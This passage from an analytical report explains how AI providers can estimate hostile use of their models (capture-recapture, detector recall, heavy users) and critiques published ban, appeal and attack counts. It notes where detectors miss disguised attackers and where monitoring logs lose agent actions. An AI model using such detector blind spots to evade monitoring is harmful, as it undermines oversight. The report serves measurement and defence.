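This method works only if the criminal was typical. Suppose there were 10,000 conspicuous hostile sessions, of which the provider confirmed 60%, and 20,000 disguised ones, of which it confirmed 3%. That gives 6,000 + 600 = 6,600 confirmed cases. If the seized server belonged to a careless criminal whose sessions were all conspicuous, the provider would divide 6,600 by 60% and estimate 11,000 hostile sessions when there were really 30,000.

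Bekker and Davis note that this kind of bias is natural in many fields. For instance, doctors are less likely to diagnose diseases with few symptoms. Some methods allow the chance of a label to vary from case to case, but the analyst must then know how it varies or make further assumptions. The survey also assumes that every labelled case is a true one, which is wrong for a provider that has suspended innocent customers. Recent months are a further problem because many of their labels have not arrived yet.

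### Comparing two ways of finding hostile accounts

A provider can estimate how many hostile accounts it has never found by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Suppose the provider's detector leads to 400 confirmed hostile accounts in a month, and reports from victims and other companies lead to 300. Sixty accounts appear on both lists. The detector therefore found 60 of the 300 reported accounts, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all hostile accounts, the total is

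400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000.

The two lists contain 640 different accounts, so about 1,360 hostile accounts would still be unidentified. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also gives the statistician Chapman's version of the simple formula, which reduces its bias. With Chapman's version, the estimated total is 1,978, plus or minus about 400.

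That margin covers chance but not the method's main assumption, which is that the two lists are independent. In practice, a careless attacker is more likely to trigger the detector and also more likely to annoy a victim. The following population would produce exactly the same lists:

| | Careless accounts | Careful accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hostile accounts | 400 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
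| Found by the detector | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Found through reports | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| On both lists | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The true total is 4,400, more than twice the estimate, even though the lists are independent within each group. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that this bias arises when some individuals are less likely than others to appear on either list. If attackers' carefulness affected only whether the detector flagged them, and every hostile account were equally likely to be reported, the estimate would not be biased.

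The provider's own procedures can also link the lists. If staff who handle reports check the detector's alerts before deciding which reports to pursue, the overlap might rise to 150, which would lower the estimate to 800. If the provider bans accounts as soon as the detector flags them, victims have less time to report them, so the overlap might fall to 30, which would raise the estimate to 4,000. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) calls these two patterns positive and negative dependence.

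Matching errors have a similar effect. Outside reports may name an IP address or a campaign instead of an account. If the provider failed to match 20 of the 60 shared accounts, it would estimate 3,000.

The estimate leaves out accounts that neither method could ever find. Another 1,000 hostile accounts could be copying the model through a reseller without triggering the detector or harming anyone who would report them. The counts would still be 400, 300 and 60, and the estimate would still be 2,000.

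A third list lets an analyst allow for links between pairs of lists, but the data can't test for every kind of link among all three. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. When the simulated logs lost records independently, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then raised the losses by a fifth for the actions that one of the logs could not record. The interval now contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider, so an analyst would have had no warning.

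Doerfler and colleagues recommend replacing one of the lists with a random sample, which is safer because random selection makes the lists independent, however biased the other one is. Suppose the provider has a million accounts, and its detector has found 400 hostile ones. Investigators then examine 10,000 accounts chosen at random and find 20 hostile ones, four of which the detector had already found. The 16 new ones come from a 1% sample, so they represent about 1,600 accounts, and the total is again about 2,000. The margin of error is wide, at nearly 800 either way, because there are so few cases. The method also assumes that the investigators judge every account correctly.

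### When a few customers send most of the requests

Estimates by session or request can also depend heavily on a few customers. *ServeGen* (2025) found that 29 of a commercial language model's 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that hosts thousands of models. Most users sent relatively few requests, and the researchers suggest that some of the heaviest users may be automated applications or proxy services.

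A few customers can also account for much of one kind of use. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations involved generating fiction, but that heavy users dominated this activity. One user returned to much the same story in more than 30 conversations. A few dedicated attackers could inflate the hostile share of sessions, just as persistent programs inflated request totals at the decoy servers.

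A heavy customer can distort the estimate without attacking anything. Suppose one honest company runs 3% of the example's sessions, or 300,000, and its unusual software triggers false alarms in 60,000 of them. If the company moves to a competitor, the provider is left with 90,000 flags in 9.7 million sessions, or 0.93%, which is less than the 1% it expects from false alarms alone. If the provider still uses a specificity of 0.99, its estimate of attack sessions drops from 63,000 to zero, even though no attackers have left.

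The provider can guard against this by measuring specificity separately for its largest customers. It should also calculate its margins of error by redrawing whole accounts at random instead of single sessions, because sessions from one account tend to be alike. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly redraws whole papers instead of individual comparisons.

### What to report

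A number such as "0.4% of traffic was hostile" is of little use unless readers know what the provider counted and how. The table shows what the provider in the example could publish, assuming that 45 of the 60 authorised testers in the audit had registered and that reviewers identified the other 15 by asking them.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Sessions, each ending after 30 minutes without a request |
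| Period and coverage | One month; all products except those whose text the provider does not keep |
| Detector | Version number and threshold; flagged 150,000 of 10 million sessions |
| Accuracy | Specificity 0.99; recall 0.80 on testers' attacks, perhaps 0.40 on disguised ones |
| Audit | 500 random flags, with the date of the verdicts |
| Declared testers | About 13,500 flagged sessions, plus 4,500 from testers who had not registered |
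| Unknown intent | 14% of flags, or about 21,000 sessions |
| Largest senders | Share of the confirmed hostile sessions that came from the ten busiest accounts |
| Hostile sessions | 15,000 to 41,250 at a recall of 0.80; 30,000 to 82,500 at 0.40 |

The provider should give the sampling error beside the last row, because the ranges reflect only the unknown cases and the two recall values. The date of the verdicts matters because later evidence may resolve some of the unknown cases. If the provider revises the figures for an earlier month, it should publish both the old and new ones.

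Changes to the detector need the most care. If the flagged share rises from 1.5% to 2% in the month a new version is introduced, readers can't tell whether attacks increased or the new version is more sensitive. Running both versions on the same month's traffic would show how much of the rise comes from the new version. Dobi and colleagues make a similar comparison whenever they replace the model that guides their sampling. They also save each day's sampled items and weights, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model, so they can trace any published figure back to the items behind it.

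## What do published counts of attacks and banned accounts measure?

Outside readers can't use these methods because they have no access to the logs. They rely on what AI companies and security firms publish, mostly totals of banned accounts, selected case studies and counts of "attacks" on decoys. The counts use different units and rarely come with a denominator. Anthropic's total of banned accounts rose almost eightfold in six months, but the published figures don't show whether hostile use rose.

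### Anthropic's banned accounts

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Earlier totals come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from previous editions of *System Trust and Reporting*, published in August 2025 and January 2026. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, published by No AI Lockout, a campaign site that collects companies' disclosures about account restrictions.

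| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The last two columns are approximate, since some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

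Anthropic's published ban figures are counts of accounts, not people. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts alongside them, so outsiders can't calculate the share that was banned. That would require the number of accounts that were open at any point during the period. The number of current users would be a poor substitute, because many banned accounts may have existed for only a few hours.

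The total also mixes very different offences, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. An account created in an unsupported country and used only to write a novel could count the same as one used by a ransomware gang.

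It gives no reason for the jump in 2026 either. The company widened its stated grounds for bans, but that change in wording can't explain the jump by itself. In 2025 its pages described bans only for breaking the usage policy, and the January 2026 edition added the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. That edition already covered the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, and the wording was the same six months later, when the total was 11.4 million.

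Automated sign-ups are another candidate. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically, use up the free trials and move on to new accounts. An operator who kept 20,000 accounts running and lost each one after a week would cause 520,000 bans in six months. About 19 such operators could account for the whole rise. (The one-week lifetime is invented.)

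The appeal rate is weak evidence against this explanation. People who run throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal bans, so a surge in such accounts should have lowered the rate. It hardly changed, going from 3.6 appeals per 100 bans before the jump to 3.5 after it. However, an operator who automates sign-ups could also automate appeals.

### What a reversed ban shows

A reversed ban suggests a false positive. If every reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic made at least 42,000 wrongful bans, equal to about 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026. Reviewers may have restored some guilty users, which would lower that minimum.

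The real number is probably higher, because a wrongful ban enters the count only if the user appeals and the reviewer agrees:

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed).

Neither share is public. The table shows how much depends on them.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Compared with all bans |
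|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 80% | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.68 million | 15% |

An innocent user may have good reasons not to appeal. Opening a new free account may be quicker, and Anthropic's appeal form works only for people who log in with the banned account. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* warns that misusing its complaints process may lead to action, which could put off a user who isn't sure of the rules.

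The 10.6% success rate of appeals is probably higher than the share of all bans that were mistaken, because innocent users probably appeal more often than guilty ones. The success rate has tripled since late 2025, but this may have happened because Anthropic made more mistakes, because its reviewers became more generous, or because they worked through a backlog.

Companies also correct mistakes without an appeal. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, records that on 5 June a fault wrongly suspended some users' accounts and that OpenAI restored access itself. A count of successful appeals would presumably leave these users out. The company also has to decide which suspensions the fault caused. In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, one user is told in a reply that their ban came a day before a mass suspension, so a specialised team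 had reviewed it separately.

### Case reports are not counts

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports, but no total of banned accounts. The company's reports on disrupted misuse describe selected operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, contains eight case studies. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers two clusters of accounts, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, covers two operations. The later reports have lower counts because their subjects were narrower, so the decrease is not evidence that misuse fell.

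OpenAI publishes counts for the European Union, as the Digital Services Act requires, but it counts actions rather than users. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions, each counted separately. OpenAI also files warnings under "suspension". A single user who received a warning and later lost the account could therefore appear in the tables as both a suspension and a termination, even though OpenAI never suspended that user.

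Google's reports cover more than misuse of its own models. The May edition of its threat tracker combines evidence from Gemini, from break-ins that its Mandiant business investigated for clients, and from Google's own research. One of its main cases is a previously unknown software flaw that criminals planned to exploit on a large scale. Google has high confidence that they used an AI model to find the flaw, but doesn't believe the model was Gemini. Adding up the cases in the May edition would therefore not give a total for Gemini. Google says the November edition covers other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

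Google is sometimes even less specific about quantity. In February, Google (2026) reported "frequent" attempts by private companies to copy its models and said that it had disabled the accounts involved. A reader can't use the word "frequent" to judge whether attempts increase the next year.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts their behaviour by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic chose accounts whose activities it knew enough about to classify. Careless attackers and those who stayed active for a long time probably leave more detail, so the sample may contain too many of them. The sample is also tiny compared with the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic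 banned in the second half of 2025 alone, though nobody outside the company knows how many of those bans concerned cyber attacks.

The sample is useful for learning which techniques attackers use with Claude, but it can't show how common those attackers are. A larger sample next year might only mean that Anthropic's investigators wrote more detailed notes.

### Why a count can rise without more hostility

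A company that gains customers will ban more accounts even if the same small fraction of customers is hostile. A better detector will find attackers the old one missed. A new rule can prohibit uses that were previously allowed. A new model attracts people who want to test its limits, including academics and students running public sets of dangerous prompts, so flags may jump for a few weeks and then subside.

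A provider can separate some of these causes with two simple checks. Suppose it correctly bans 1,000 accounts one month and 2,000 the next. The table shows three hypothetical explanations for the doubling.

| Month | Accounts | Hostile accounts | Share caught | Bans | Bans per million accounts | Bans the old detector would produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 1 million | 2,500 | 40% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
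| More users | 2 million | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Better detector | 1 million | 2,500 | 80% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| More hostility | 1 million | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If bans rose only because the service gained users, the rate stays at 1,000 per million accounts. If they rose only because the detector improved, running the old detector on the new month's traffic still produces 1,000 bans. Only a rise in the hostile share raises both figures. An outsider who has only the number of bans can't calculate either one.

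A rise in hostile accounts can matter even when it comes only from growth in users. In that row, users were no more likely to be hostile, but the number of hostile accounts doubled, which matters to their victims and to the staff who investigate them.

To account for new rules, the provider can publish bans separately for each rule, so that readers can leave out any rule that didn't exist the year before. To check for a burst of testing on a new model, it can wait a month or two and see whether the flags subside. It can also count how many flagged prompts match public test sets, though attackers copy from those sets too.

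Counts can also fall when misuse hasn't. The number of accounts Anthropic banned dropped by 37% between late 2024 and early 2025, but its figures don't show whether misuse fell, its detectors missed more, or operators opened fewer accounts.

### The same problem in denial-of-service attacks

Internet researchers have tested how well published attack counts agree. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a server with traffic until it can't serve its users. Companies that sell protection against these attacks publish regular reports on them. Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *The Age of DDoScovery*, read 24 such reports from 22 companies and compared ten sets of attack data from 2019 to mid-2023.

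The data covered two kinds of attack. In a direct-path attack, the attacking machines send traffic straight to the target. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to other servers with the target's address forged as the sender, and those servers send much larger replies to the target. The data came from two network telescopes (Merit's ORION and CAIDA's), two networks of decoys, the protection companies Netscout and Akamai, and a European internet exchange, where networks swap traffic.

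Most of the company reports, which largely covered 2022, described an overall increase in attacks, but they agreed less about each type. Five reported more direct-path attacks and none reported fewer, while two reported more reflection attacks and three reported fewer. Hiesgen and colleagues found that even the most detailed reports didn't clearly explain how the company identified attacks. Some reports selected figures that made the danger look greater, and a 500% rise could amount to only a small number of attacks. The researchers also warn that marketing concerns may lead companies to revise what their technical staff wrote.

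The underlying data sets agreed only partly. Direct-path attacks rose over the whole period in four of the five data sets that covered them, but fell slightly in Akamai's. Reflection attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021 in all five data sets that covered them, but no two of these followed the same trend throughout the period.

Hiesgen and colleagues measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 if two series always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. The statistically significant correlations between weekly counts were 0.16 to 0.39 for direct-path attacks and 0.17 to 0.59 for reflection attacks. After smoothing, Akamai's and the exchange's counts of direct-path attacks had a correlation of −0.45, so one tended to be high when the other was low. Akamai's data included only customers who could reroute a whole block of addresses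 through its network, which may explain much of the difference.

The study also compared the individual targets recorded by two telescopes and two decoy networks. Of 28.5 million targets, counting each address once per day, only 0.55% appeared in all four sources. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the telescopes detect direct-path attacks and the decoys detect reflection attacks. A target could appear in all four only if attackers used both methods against it on the same day. Sources of the same type overlapped more. One decoy network shared 57% of its targets with the other, and ORION shared 87% of its targets with CAIDA's much larger telescope.

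The four academic sources still missed most of the targets the companies recorded. Together they had 23% of the targets in a sample of Netscout's alerts and 33% of Akamai's targets. Some of the missed attacks were probably of kinds that telescopes and decoys can't detect.

The study gives reason to distrust a trend in AI misuse that only one provider reports. The trend in reflection attacks in 2020 and 2021 is persuasive because five sources with different customers and methods all showed it. No comparable set of sources exists for AI models, and each provider counts its own bans by its own rules.

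Lists of known attackers agree even less than attack counts do. Security firms sell or give away threat-intelligence feeds, which list addresses, domain names and files that the firms have linked to attacks. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared dozens of public and commercial feeds and found that most had little in common. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading paid services. For the 22 groups of attackers that both services tracked, their lists overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average.

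Both lists could be accurate despite the low overlap, since each firm may be reporting what attacked its own customers. But a customer who counts the entries in one feed is measuring that firm's coverage more than the number of attackers. By the logic of capture-recapture, such a small overlap could also mean that both firms miss most of what these groups do, unless the firms look in different places.

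### 972 attacks a day

Some widely repeated figures for attacks on AI systems come from security firms' decoys. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reported that decoys run by their company, Pillar Security, captured 35,000 "attack sessions" between December 2025 and January 2026. They described a criminal supply chain for finding exposed AI servers, checking that they work and selling access to them.

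Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* repeated this as 972 attacks per day. That average implies a period of 36 days, but Cohen and Fogel also gave the period as 40 days, which would make the average 875. The headline made a bigger change by attributing all the attacks to one campaign. Cohen and Fogel had attributed the 35,000 sessions to multiple threat actors, including the named campaign.

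How alarming the number is depends on what counts as an attack. 79% of requests to OllamaDrama's decoys were only queries about which models or software the server had. If the same were true of Pillar's sessions, about 200 a day would have gone further. This is only an illustration, because sessions and requests are different units and Pillar's decoys may have attracted different kinds of visitors. Traffic to Pillar's decoys also can't show how often criminals attack an average company's AI server.

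Pillar sells protection for AI systems, so a large number of attacks is good for its business, and it has little incentive to subtract harmless scanners before announcing a total. That doesn't make the campaign any less real, and firms that sell protection may be the only ones willing to pay for the decoys. Google has a similar interest. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the company's November threat report together with a product for defending against such threats.

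Journalists can inflate a count without having an interest in doing so. *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* (Underhill, 2026) used the total from GreyNoise's decoys, which included a campaign that GreyNoise had said was probably the work of security researchers.

### What readers would need to compare providers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish at least one figure in the same unit for the same period. Each counts the reports of child sexual abuse material it sends to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports and Anthropic 15,079, a ratio of about eight to one. The companies differ in how many users they have and in what those users can upload or create, so the ratio doesn't show that OpenAI's users behave worse. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against known material, so its total also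 depends on how many people upload images.

A fair comparison of bans would require each provider to use the same unit and publish how many accounts were open during the period and which products the count covers. Each provider would also have to separate bans for attacks from bans for location or payment fraud, and say how many of the banned accounts it had linked to a common operator. It should track appeals of the period's bans until reviewers have decided every case. Without these details, a provider that bans suspicious accounts at sign-up could appear to face far more attacks than one that waits for them to do harm.

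Europe's standard templates solve only part of this. OpenAI's first comparable report covers all of 2025, while Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) starts in May and covers only some features of Claude.ai. Anthropic says the templates don't always suit a service like its own, and OpenAI warns that differences in services, users and legal duties may prevent direct comparison. These are sensible reasons to read the numbers cautiously, but they don't explain why Anthropic doesn't break down its worldwide bans or why OpenAI gives no worldwide total.

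The protection companies in the DDoS study had clearer reasons for withholding data. Detailed records could identify customers who had been attacked, which raises privacy and reputational concerns. Contracts or rules also often prevent sharing among several parties. AI providers could make the same arguments about their customers. They might also worry that a detailed breakdown would show attackers which methods go undetected.

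Hiesgen and colleagues found ways around some of these objections. Companies shared weekly attack counts relative to their level in the first 15 weeks, so outsiders could compare trends without learning the absolute numbers. To compare targets, the academics sent their own lists of targets to the companies, which reported how much of each list matched their records. AI providers could publish counts of hostile accounts relative to a starting period, or let a trusted outsider compare their lists of confirmed operators, without showing anyone their customers' prompts.
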